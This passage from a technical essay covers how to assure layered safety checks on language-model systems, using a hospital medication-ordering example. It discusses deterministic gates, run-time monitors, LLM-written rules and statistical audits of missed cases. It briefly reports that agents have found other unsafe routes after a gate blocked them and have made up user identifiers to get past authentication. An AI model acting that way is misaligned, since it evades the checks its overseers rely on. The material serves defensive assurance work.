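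The hospital's rule layer isn't perfect either, since it missed 100 dangerous orders, but one of its rules might still catch every case of one hazard. Suppose the hazard is a single order whose daily dose exceeds the limit in the hospital's table. The rule reads the drug, dose and frequency from fields that the ordering software fills in, converts the units, and compares the daily dose with the limit. It stops the order if the dose is over the limit or the table has no entry for the drug. Staff can check every drug in the table, and a proof can cover every possible dose. The rule is then complete for this hazard, although it doesn't catch two individually safe orders that add up to an overdose.

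A list of text patterns for dangerous commands can't be complete, because there is no limit to the number of ways to write a command that deletes a database, and the list contains only those that someone thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) point out in *Assurance 2.0* that, in general, an argument that goes through a list of hazards one by one needs evidence that the list is complete. With a list of *permitted* operations, the system blocks everything else, so if an agent may only read from a database, nobody has to list the dangerous commands.

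*Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) states this limit precisely. It describes a gate, a deterministic check that runs before an AI system acts and removes options that can't succeed given the state of a customer's account. Passing the gate shows only that an option meets none of the written conditions for removal, and only if the account data is recent enough. Likewise, an order may pass the dose rule only because the patient's recorded weight is a year old.

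### A verified monitor around an unverified component

In the examples above, the language model checks what people or other software have done. In a design known as Simplex or run-time assurance, the unverified component, such as a language model that operates hospital software, does the work itself. A small, verified monitor checks each action the model proposes. If the action would break a safety condition, the monitor blocks it and hands control to a simple, verified fallback, which might hold a medication order for a pharmacist. The model can't overrule the monitor or the fallback.

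Littlewood and Rushby analyse a close relative of this design for aircraft, in which a monitor raises an alarm and other systems take over. The rate of dangerous failures is at most

M + F × P

where F is the failure rate of the working component, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. With a P of 0.001, the monitor removes nearly all the risk except M. Aircraft guidelines give credit in the same lopsided way. They suggest that a system can reach Level A, the highest level of assurance, if the working component meets only Level C but the monitor meets Level A.

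This is a way to use a language model without relying on it for safety, but safety then depends on the monitor, which also causes all the false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a false alarm is itself dangerous, the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that its false alarms would be rare. A hospital can't assume that holding an order is always safe, because a patient with a severe infection may need an antibiotic within the hour.

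A 2005 aircraft incident shows how a monitor can fail to help even if its software has no faults. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in others. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, but it meant that the main computers could block the alarm from the computer that monitored them.

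The other incident, in 1997, involved an Airbus A300 that had stalled. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so proving the software correct would not have revealed that roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data.

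Software for AI agents can fall short of the design in more ordinary ways. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes four deterministic gates on an agent's tool calls. If a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the call through. This avoids new false alarms and may be reasonable for customer service, but an auditor couldn't treat such a gate as a verified monitor without also proving that it never crashes.

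An agent can still cause harm after an action is blocked, by trying something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that agents have found other unsafe routes after a gate blocked the direct one. It concludes that run-time monitors are the most practical method available but give guarantees only for the next step or the next few. The survey also reports that agents have made up user identifiers that got past authentication checks, so a monitor in a hospital should take the patient's identity from the login session, never from the model's output.

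### What a deterministic gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies a gate of this kind can enforce. The gate has to decide before each action takes effect and can't undo it afterwards. It must stop every violation and never interfere with a sequence of actions that complies with the policy. Ray proves that a deterministic gate can do this if and only if the policy meets two conditions.

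- Every violation happens at a definite point, so that some action is the one that breaks the policy. Computer scientists call this a safety property.
- The gate can recognize that point from its own memory of past actions, the proposed action, and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts that it receives from outside.

Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and payments. It can enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total, as long as a trusted clock supplies the date. It can also enforce "send nothing after the user withdraws access", but not "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because nothing has gone wrong yet when the payment goes out, and if the confirmation never comes, it is too late to take the payment back.

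Another of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. The gate can look up the recipient, but only a fallible judge, such as a language model, can decide whether the text contains personal information. The theorem assumes that the facts the gate receives from outside are correct. If the judge makes a mistake, the gate still applies the policy exactly, but to the wrong facts.

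The hospital's hazards divide in the same way. A cap on the total daily dose is like the payment cap, and "give nothing after the doctor cancels the order" is like the withdrawal of access. But "don't give a drug to which the patient's notes mention an allergy" needs a judge. The hospital could make this rule enforceable by requiring doctors to record allergies in a structured field. Doctors would still have to fill in the field correctly, but the rule would no longer depend on a model's reading of the notes.

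Rules need to be analysable as well as enforceable. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no general procedure can determine whether a set of rules will ever stop anything. Such a procedure does exist for a more limited language, in which totals only increase and each rule compares one total with a fixed number. That language can still express caps, quotas and withdrawn access, so a team that wants to make claims about its rules has a good reason to accept the limits.

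Ray also shows why a judge's error rates don't determine how safe the whole system will be. Two systems with the same judge can behave identically without a gate, but once a gate blocks something, one can stop while the other proposes a new violation. Testers have to run the agent with the gate in place to find out which kind they have.

### When a language model writes the rules

Policies usually exist as ordinary text, and turning them into formal rules takes skilled work. Some systems give this job to a language model. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which protects robots that take their plans from a language model. A separate, trusted language model, which the researchers call the "root of trust", writes safety specifications in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. An algorithm then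 works out which actions satisfy them. For a robot in a hospital corridor, "never enter the operating room" might become

□ ¬ enter(operating_room)

where □ means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". From then on, the algorithm enforces the formula exactly, and arguing with it has no effect.

*NOMOS* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use software tools. A language model translates a written policy into gates, which the system checks before using them. The gates then run without any model. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, the translation took 40 model calls and cost $1.02 with a leading commercial model. A smaller model run on the researchers' own machines produced gates that worked about as well.

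The researchers also compared the gates with a language model that, like PolicyGuard, read each conversation and judged the agent's actions. The agent completed 32% of tasks correctly in all five attempts with the gates, and 16% with a locally run model as the judge (the 95% interval for the difference was 6 to 26 points). In separate attack tests, the agent tried to use an attacker's account or password in 183 of 432 cases, and the gates refused every such call. Gates should enforce this kind of rule perfectly, because checking whether an account number is the right one is an exact comparison.

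The remaining risk is that the model mistranslates the policy. Suppose the hospital's policy is "no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours", and the model turns it into a counter that resets at midnight. A patient could then receive 3 grams at 10 p.m. and another 3 grams at 2 a.m., because the counter would show only 3 grams on each day. A proof that the counter never lets a day's total exceed 4 grams would still be correct, but it wouldn't protect the patient. The mistranslation would affect every order of that kind until someone noticed, whereas a wrong verdict from a model layer affects one order.

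In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, an error in translating the policy makes the rule imperfect, so the chance of such an error belongs in p_B. If the language model that translated the policy also serves as the model layer, it may misread the policy in the same way in both roles. That risk belongs in C, and improving either layer cannot reduce its effect.

A translation made once, before the system runs, is easier to check than one made while it is running. A pharmacist who understands the policy can go through the finished rules with a programmer and try cases on both sides of each boundary, including midnight. If a model writes new specifications for each situation, as it may for a robot that moves between rooms, nobody can review them all beforehand. An auditor would then have to sample the translations and estimate an error rate, as with any other model output.

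### What the new standards cover

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses of AI, each with a counterpart in this section. The first is AI inside a safety function, such as a model layer that can stop an order. The second is AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function protects people from that equipment, as in run-time assurance. The third is AI that helps design a safety function, as the translating model in *NOMOS* does.

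TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes properties, risks and methods but sets no requirements for a product to meet. ISO and IEC are also developing a technical specification, TS 22440, in several parts. The proposed scope of the second part, on guidance, again includes both AI within a safety function and conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when a comment period on it closed on April 11, 2026.

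One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that methods for assuring AI are two to four steps behind its deployment.

### Credit or no credit

Some engineers would give the model layer no safety credit. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* advised colleagues to "box it in and prove it", which amounts to run-time assurance. Wahi similarly calls the model an advisor and would never let it override a rule.

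Three good reasons support this view. A measured miss rate holds only for the model version and mix of cases tested, and an adversary can change the mix. No list of conditions describes what the model will stop, so nobody can show that it stops every instance of a given hazard. And if the rest of the system is safe enough without the model, a silent update to the model can't make the system unsafe, provided the model can only add stops and not lift the rules' stops.

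Giving the model layer no credit leaves some hazards with no credited protection. Wahi calls language models the only scalable way to judge meaning, and lists three kinds of judging error that have no mechanical remedy, including ranking problems in the wrong order of severity. A hospital that gives the model no credit for finding allergies in patient notes must have a pharmacist read the notes, change how doctors record allergies, or accept the risk.

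The other position is that diversity deserves some credit if there is evidence for it. A telecoms engineer in the same set of interviews argued that one AI system should generate the guardrails and a separate one the code they guard, just as developers shouldn't test their own work. That is sensible advice, but it isn't evidence of independence, since Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately. Littlewood and Rushby make a better case by pointing out that two diverse channels can still be much safer than one, even if they aren't independent and their failure rates can't be multiplied.

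The credit given to the model layer should then equal its measured benefit. The hospital's rule layer alone misses 100 dangerous orders, and both layers together miss 46, so the model layer reduces the misses by a factor of 2.2. Multiplying the miss rates would have given a factor of 10. A factor of 2.2 is well below the minimum for SIL 1, but the model layer still catches 54 dangerous orders that the rules miss.

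There is more reason to rely on a model layer if it uses information that the other layers lack. Ray proves that no combination of checks can do better than the best possible test of the information they share. Current judges may be far from that limit, so a second judge given the same text can still help. But a layer that also receives the patient's lab results may catch dangerous orders that no check could identify from the order alone.

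Giving the model layer limited credit seems reasonable for hazards that come from ordinary mistakes, such as prescribing errors, where past cases are a fair guide to future ones. Credit is much harder to defend where someone may be searching for inputs that get through, because the orders that matter are then the ones the test didn't include. In either case, the managers should measure the model layer on the dangerous orders that the rule layer misses, separately for each hazard, and record which version of the model the provider was serving. If the provider replaces that version, the credit should drop to zero until the managers have repeated the test.

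## Estimating missed cases from a sample of live traffic

The hospital example states that 46 dangerous orders get past both layers. A real hospital would have to estimate that number, and the estimate would depend on how many orders it checked and which ones.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose testers run the system on n randomly chosen dangerous orders and it misses none. If the true joint miss rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest p at which a result this good would still have at least a 5% chance. Here the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If the system stops all 300 dangerous orders in a sample, the testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%.

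To show that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 dangerous orders without a joint miss. If they find one joint miss, they need about 47,400 orders to support the same claim. Yang's five layers together missed two of 560 dangerous actions, or 0.36%, but because the sample is small, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.1%.

A team that assumes independence can make the same claim from only 300 orders. If neither layer misses any of them, each layer's miss rate is below 1 in 100, and the product is 1 in 10,000. Without the assumption, those 300 orders show only that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 100. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from assuming independence, and even a tiny correlation can make the claim wrong. If each layer misses 1% of dangerous orders, a correlation (φ) of 0.01 between their misses doubles the joint miss rate.

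For layers this good, testing the independence assumption with an equivalence test on the odds ratio would take about 180,000 dangerous cases, six times as many as measuring the joint miss rate directly. Even if the layers passed, their joint miss rate could still be nearly twice the product of their individual miss rates.

These bounds also depend on conditions that *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) sets out for any filter that decides which items people will review. The sample must be random, the labels must be correct, and the developers must finalize the filter before anyone looks at the labels. If the hospital's staff find a miss and write a rule for it, they can't certify the new system by rerunning the same orders and need fresh ones.

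Dangerous orders are also rare. If one order in a thousand were dangerous, the hospital would have to process 30 million orders to collect 30,000 dangerous ones, and someone would have to recognize them.

### Why checking the stopped orders is not enough

Pharmacists already look at the orders that the software stops. If the two layers' false alarms are independent, the hospital's system stops 30,724 orders, of which 954 are dangerous. Suppose the pharmacists check every stopped order and base the audit on the results.

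| | True value | From stopped orders only |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer's miss rate | 10% | 5.7% |
| Dangerous orders that both layers miss | 46 | 0 |
| Error correlation (φ) | 0.40 | −0.06 |

The pharmacists checked only orders that at least one layer had stopped, so they can't find a dangerous order that every layer missed. Each layer also looks better than it is. The rule layer, for example, stopped 900 of the 954 dangerous orders they found, so it seems to have missed only 54. The most serious error is that the correlation between the layers' misses turns slightly negative, which would lead the audit to conclude that the layers complement each other.

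Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, if doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, the first test's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) will look too high and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) too low. Some studies check negative results in a different way. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers watched for later signs of a clot. A hospital does much the same if it learns about passed orders only from incident reports, and it will overlook dangerous orders that did no visible harm.

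People who see only what a search found also tend to overrate the search. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) recounts a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents from a lawsuit about a train accident. They stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. The searches may have seemed successful because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant.

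However many stopped cases an auditor labels, those labels alone cannot rule out that every passed case is dangerous. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing the real situation with one in which the stopped cases and their labels are the same but every passed case is dangerous. An auditor who labels only stopped cases sees the same data in both, so any valid upper bound on missed cases has to allow for the second.

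In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that uses labels from some of the passed cases. It assumes that the unchecked cases with a given test result contain the same share of positives as the checked ones. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests. An auditor of the hospital's two layers would make a separate estimate for each combination of verdicts. The assumption holds if the hospital picks orders to check at random within each combination, but not if pharmacists pick the ones that look odd.

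The correction needs at least one checked case among the negatives, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* warns that the correction is inadequate when there are few false negatives. Of the 969,276 orders that the hospital passed, 46 are dangerous. If pharmacists check a random 10,000 of these orders, there is about a 62% chance that they will find no dangerous ones, which makes the corrected estimate zero. If they find one, the estimate will be 97, so no result gives an estimate close to 46.

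### Sampling what passed

In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers usually read only those that search terms or software pick out. They routinely check for missed documents with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the rest. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate the share of the remaining documents that are relevant to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence.

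That margin is too wide to be useful for rare cases. Two percent of the hospital's passed orders is about 19,400, but only 1,000 of all its orders are dangerous. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes specifying sample sizes by margin of error because it makes estimates of recall look more precise than they are.

A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how little such a sample can establish. Deal Genius read 2,397 of the roughly 591,000 documents its searches had left out and found two that were relevant. One further search term then found 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, the court's special master, Favro, estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained in a pool that had grown to 662,502. He thought the 28 new documents cast doubt on the sampling test.

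But the 28 documents don't contradict the sample, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. The sample's real weakness is that it found only two relevant documents, so the estimate is very imprecise. The exact 90% confidence bounds run from about 100 to about 1,700 relevant documents in the larger pool. Favro's stronger argument was that a low rate can mislead when relevant documents are rare. The searches in dispute had produced only 54 documents, so 530 more would be a lot, even though they would make up less than 0.1% of the pool.

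Suppose the hospital's pharmacists check 10,000 randomly chosen passed orders and find nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 passed orders could still be dangerous, or about 290 of all 969,276. The system stopped 954 dangerous orders, so its miss rate could be as high as 290/(954 + 290), or 23%. The true rate is 4.6%, but a sample of 10,000 is too small to show that it is below 20%.

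The pharmacists can check a random sample of the 30,724 stopped orders instead of checking them all to get the 954. If they check 2,000 and find 62 dangerous ones, they can use a lower bound of about 765 for the whole group. The maximum miss rate then rises only from 23% to about 27.5%, with at least 90% confidence. The passed orders contribute most of the uncertainty, so extra labels help most there. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies less exact intervals for this kind of two-part estimate and points out that relying on a single best estimate can lead a court to accept a seriously incomplete set of documents.

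To show that fewer than 100 dangerous orders got through, the pharmacists would have to check about 28,600 randomly chosen passed orders and find no dangerous ones. Even though the claim is true, the system would fail this test about three times in four, because the sample would usually include at least one of the 46 dangerous orders that got through. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the number of labels needed, which applies even if the auditor picks each case based on earlier results. For a method that wrongly certifies a system at most 5% of the time and clears a system with no misses at least 95% of the time, the limit here is about 8,700 passed orders on average.

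### Checking suspicious orders more often

Most of the orders that pharmacists label in a random sample are plainly safe. The hospital can get a better estimate by checking suspicious orders at a higher rate, as long as it knows each order's chance of selection. Each dangerous order the pharmacists find then counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose a separate language model, used only for the audit, flags 31,055 of the passed orders as suspicious, and these include 40 of the 46 dangerous ones. Pharmacists check 5,000 of the flagged orders and 5,000 of the other 938,221. Each dangerous order found in the flagged sample counts as 6.2 orders, and each one found in the unflagged sample counts as 188. Over many repetitions, the weighted total would average 46. Its standard error, which is its typical distance from the true value, would be about 36, compared with about 66 for a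 simple random sample of 10,000.

Sampling by score weakens the guarantee, though. If the pharmacists find nothing dangerous among the 5,000 unflagged orders they label, the unflagged orders as a whole could still include about 560 dangerous ones, compared with 290 in the entire pool after a random sample of 10,000 with no dangerous orders. This is because the lower limit on labels covers every possible arrangement of dangerous orders, including those in which the auditing model flags none of them. Sampling by score makes the estimate more precise if the scores are informative, but it can't improve the worst case. A hospital that cares about both precision and the worst case could use 9,000 of its labels on unflagged orders, which would lower the 560 to about 310.

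Every order must have some chance of selection. If the hospital never checks orders below a certain score, weighting can't account for the dangerous ones among them. This matters most if the hospital uses its own layers' scores to choose the sample, because a dangerous order that both layers missed may have received a very low score from each.

### Planting dangerous orders

Testers can also write dangerous orders for fictitious patients, send them through the live system, and withdraw any it misses before they reach a ward. If the system stops all 300 planted orders, testers can conclude, without searching a million real ones, that its miss rate on orders like these is below 1%. Planted orders also test parts of the system that replaying stored cases would skip, such as its handling of timeouts and the model version the provider is serving that day. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe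 a stricter version, in which testers state in advance how they will alter known cases, and the bound applies to alterations of that kind.

Planted orders can't show how common each kind of danger is in live traffic, or reveal a kind that nobody thought of. The people who write them may well think of the same dangers as the people who wrote the rules, and so overlook the same ones. Suppose the planted orders cover only the kinds of danger found in 90% of the hospital's dangerous orders. If the system misses 1% of those orders and 37% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 4.6%, but the planted orders will suggest 1%.

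### Labels that are sometimes wrong

All of these calculations assume that pharmacists recognize the dangerous orders they review, but people who review large numbers of cases often miss what they are looking for. Grossman and Cormack cite an experiment in which human reviewers found between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, and 59% on average.

Planted orders can also measure how often the pharmacists overlook dangerous orders. If the hospital hides 100 known dangerous orders among the 10,000 and the pharmacists recognize 80, they probably overlook about a fifth of the real ones. The maximum number of dangerous orders after a clean sample then rises from 290 to about 290/0.8, or 363. A careful auditor would raise it a little further, because 80 out of 100 is an estimate and planted orders may be easier to spot than real ones.

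Many evaluators now use a language model as the labeller because it can label every case cheaply. But counting its labels gives a biased result, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (share labelled dangerous + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that the model labels correctly, and specificity is the share of safe orders that it labels correctly. Evaluators estimate both from a calibration set, a smaller set of cases that people have also labelled.

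*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. If a model with these error rates labelled the hospital's 30,724 stopped orders, it would correctly label 831 of the 954 dangerous orders and wrongly label 953 safe ones as dangerous. The raw count would be 1,784, almost twice the true number. The share labelled dangerous would be 0.0581, and the formula gives (0.0581 + 0.968 − 1)/0.839 = 0.0311, or 954 orders.

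The correction does not work for the passed orders. The same model, which has the error rates of the auditing model in the sampling example, would label 31,055 of them dangerous, and only 40 of those labels would be right. If the hospital's estimate of the model's specificity were wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, the corrected number of dangerous orders would be off by about 1,150, when the true number is 46.

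When misses are rare, it can be better to use only human labels. Lee and colleagues compared their method, which also uses a model's labels, with having people label a random sample, keeping the number of human labels the same. By their formula, a model judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of case makes their method more precise only if the share being estimated is between about 6% and 94%. On a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

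### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two kinds of label. It takes the share of all cases that the model labels dangerous, then subtracts the model's average error on the cases that people have also labelled. If the model labels 10% of all orders dangerous, and its rate on the orders pharmacists checked is four percentage points higher than theirs, the estimate is 6%.

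Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays accurate when dangerous cases are more common in the calibration set than in live traffic, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. The results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration cases are a random sample of the cases under study. A hospital meets that condition if it picks its checked orders at random from the passed ones, but not if it reuses an old set of interesting cases.

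Estimates are still imprecise when misses are rare. In the hospital, prediction-powered inference with 10,000 human labels would have a standard error of about 1,700 orders, compared with 66 orders using the human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the model's labels, and here it would set that weight to about 0.001. The model is more useful for deciding which orders the pharmacists should check.

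A judge's error rates can also change with the answers it marks, so rates measured once may not apply everywhere. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. It measures a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, the same Mistral judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. J is the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a low value magnifies every error in the numerator. In one comparison that used a single set of error rates for both models, the corrected result favored the wrong model with high confidence.

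The language model that graded breaches in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* had several of these problems. When the researchers sent it the same prompt twice at temperature 0, the two labels differed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs. They reduced this noise by taking the majority of five judgments per response and giving identical responses the same label.

The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. Another grader classified 167 of these as breaches, so the refusals were not a random sample. Counting each refusal as "no breach" would have understated the attacks' success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

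One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Against those labels, the grader had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69, so it missed nearly a third of the breaches. Its J on this sample was only 0.21. These figures don't describe its general accuracy, because most of the 618 were hard cases on which it gave conflicting judgments or refused to answer. The researcher's labels are also imperfect, since 7% changed when the same person relabelled 124 responses later. But even on 80 responses where the grader's five judgments agreed, the researcher disagreed with it about a fifth of the time.

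### An auditing model with the same blind spots

In the sampling example, the auditing model flagged 40 of the 46 dangerous orders that got through. A real one would probably flag fewer, because the model layer has already missed these orders and language models tend to miss the same cases, as Yang's judges did.

Suppose the auditing model replaces the pharmacists altogether. It raises no false alarms and, like each layer, misses 100 of the 1,000 dangerous orders, but 30 of those 100 are among the 46 that both layers missed. It therefore finds 900 dangerous orders, including 16 that the system passed. The audit reports a miss rate of 1.8% instead of 4.6%. If the hospital used the model layer itself as the auditor and got the same verdicts, the audit would report no misses.

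The Rogan–Gladen correction barely helps. The auditing model's sensitivity over all dangerous orders is 90%, so the correction raises the estimate from 16 misses to about 18. But the auditing model caught only 16 of the 46 dangerous orders that the system passed, a sensitivity of 35%. The correction is valid only if the auditing model's error rates are the same in the cases it labels as in the calibration set, and they won't be if the calibration set is full of orders that were easy for the layers to classify. To measure the right sensitivity, people would have to find dangerous orders among the passed ones, which is the work that the auditing model was meant to replace.

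Shared blind spots do much less damage if the model only chooses which orders the pharmacists check. In the sampling example, if the auditing model flagged only 16 of the dangerous orders, the weighted estimate would still be unbiased, averaging 46. Its standard error would rise from 36 to about 75, slightly higher than a simple random sample's.

### Estimating errors without any ground truth

Some methods try to do without labels. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests when nobody knows which patients are ill. These methods are called latent-class models because they treat each case's true class as hidden and infer it from the pattern of results.

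The method needs two groups with different shares of dangerous cases, such as a hospital and a clinic. At each site, auditors measure the share of orders that both layers stop, the share that only the rule layer stops, and the share that only the model layer stops. The share that both pass follows from these three. The two sites together give six equations, which are enough to find the six unknowns: the share of dangerous orders at each site and the miss rate and false alarm rate of each layer.

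The equations hold only if each layer has the same error rates at both sites, and if the layers' errors are independent among the dangerous orders and among the safe ones. An audit of a layered system is supposed to test whether the second condition holds, but this method assumes that it does.

Suppose both sites use the hospital's two layers, with independent false alarms and a φ of 0.4 between their misses, and have enough orders that chance barely affects the estimates. The method then puts each layer's miss rate at about 6% instead of 10%, and estimates that about three of the hospital's dangerous orders get past both layers, when the real number is 46. Both estimates are too low because the correlated misses make the layers agree on dangerous orders more often than independent layers with 10% miss rates would, and the method counts the extra agreement as accuracy.

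If the layers are not independent, the data can't be used to detect the mistake of assuming they are. The method estimates six unknowns from six numbers, so it fits the data perfectly either way.

More layers make some checking possible. Yang's five layers produce 31 numbers for each group of cases, while a model with independent errors has only 11 unknowns, so an analyst can use the spare numbers to test for independence or to add correlations to the model. But different choices of correlations can fit the data about equally well while implying different miss rates. The data are least informative about the orders that matter most, those that every layer passes, because such an order leaves the same record whether it is safe or dangerous.

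A latent-class estimate of missed orders that assumes the layers err independently will usually be too low if they tend to miss the same orders. A low estimate is therefore no reason to approve the system, but a hospital still has good reason to reject it if even this estimate is unacceptably high.

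## Thresholds with an error guarantee, and what ends the guarantee

The methods in the previous section estimate how many cases a system misses at given thresholds. Developers can instead decide what miss rate they will tolerate and then look for thresholds that keep the system below it.

### Testing a grid of thresholds

Suppose the hospital uses escalation wiring with two language models. A small, cheap model gives every order a danger score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a first threshold, a larger model also scores the order, and the system stops the order if the larger model's score reaches a second threshold. The managers want the system to miss at most 5% of dangerous orders. They drew 500 dangerous orders at random as a calibration set and kept them away from everyone who wrote the prompts. The table shows how many of the 500 the system misses at each of nine pairs of thresholds.

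| First threshold | Second threshold 0.3 | Second threshold 0.5 | Second threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 17 | 24 |

The managers may prefer the pair 0.3 and 0.7, because higher thresholds mean fewer false alarms and fewer calls to the larger model. This pair missed 24 orders, or 4.8%, which is within the target. But that is hardly evidence that its true miss rate is below 5%, because a system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would do at least this well about 47% of the time. Trying nine pairs weakens the evidence further, because one of them may look good by luck.

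*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing thresholds as testing many hypotheses at once. Its method has five steps.

1. Choose a tolerated error rate α, an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it, and a grid of threshold settings. The hospital uses 5% for both α and δ.
2. Run the complete system on every calibration case at every setting, and count the errors.
3. For each setting, calculate a p-value, which here is the probability of so few errors if the true error rate were α.
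4. Keep the settings whose p-values are low enough after a correction for testing many settings.
5. Use any setting that remains. If none remains, the method recommends no setting at all.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of settings, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/9, or 0.0056. Twelve misses give a p-value of 0.0026, which passes, and 15 give 0.020, which doesn't. The four pairs with 6, 9, 11 and 12 misses pass. The managers would choose 0.2 and 0.5, the passing pair that stops the fewest orders. They can choose after seeing the results because there is at least a 95% chance that every pair that passes meets the target.

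Bonferroni's correction becomes very strict on a fine grid. A thousand values for each threshold would make a million pairs, and the hospital could accept only pairs with at most three misses. Fixed sequence testing avoids this. The managers list the pairs in advance, starting with the safest, test each one at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. They need no correction because they can't accept any bad pair without first accepting the earliest bad one on the list, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

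Suppose their list raises the first threshold to 0.3 and then starts raising the second. The miss counts are 6, 9, 15 and 17, and the last has a p-value of 0.056, so they stop at 0.3 and 0.3. Bonferroni's correction had rejected that pair. A different list would have led to a different pair, so the managers can't write the list after seeing the table, but they could use a separate set of labelled orders to decide on it.

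The method can also limit misses and false alarms together. The managers would calculate a p-value for each kind of error and use the larger one. Angelopoulos and colleagues did something similar with a two-stage image classifier. A detector first set aside images that looked unlike the training data, and a classifier then listed possible labels for the rest. They calibrated both thresholds on 8,000 images, using a grid of about a million pairs. They required the system to wrongly set aside at most 5% of images and to give a list without the right label for at most 1% of the others. With δ at 10%, the thresholds chosen by one version of the test exceeded these limits in about 10% of trials, the maximum allowed.

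### Why the layers don't have to be independent

The p-value calculation counts each order as one trial, whose outcome is whether the whole system missed the order. The orders have to be independent random draws, but the calculation assumes nothing about how the layers' errors are related, because any overlap between their misses is already reflected in the count. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the model. With a poor model, however, few or no settings pass.

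The hospital needs data to avoid making assumptions, as it did when it estimated its miss rate directly. To accept any of nine settings at a 5% limit on the miss rate, it needs at least 102 dangerous orders, even if the system misses none of them. At a limit of one in 1,000, it needs about 5,200.

A different approach is to fit a statistical model of how the scores of successive layers depend on each other, and calculate the best thresholds from that. This makes better use of a small number of labelled cases. It also avoids the grid, which grows quickly with the number of layers. Ten values for each of five thresholds make 100,000 settings. But the predicted error rate is right only if the fitted dependence is right, and a model that describes ordinary cases well may still be wrong about the rare ones that get past every layer. Developers can combine the approaches by using the statistical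 model to choose a few settings and then testing those on fresh cases.

### A guarantee that holds only on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a related method with a weaker promise. For errors that either happen or don't, it picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

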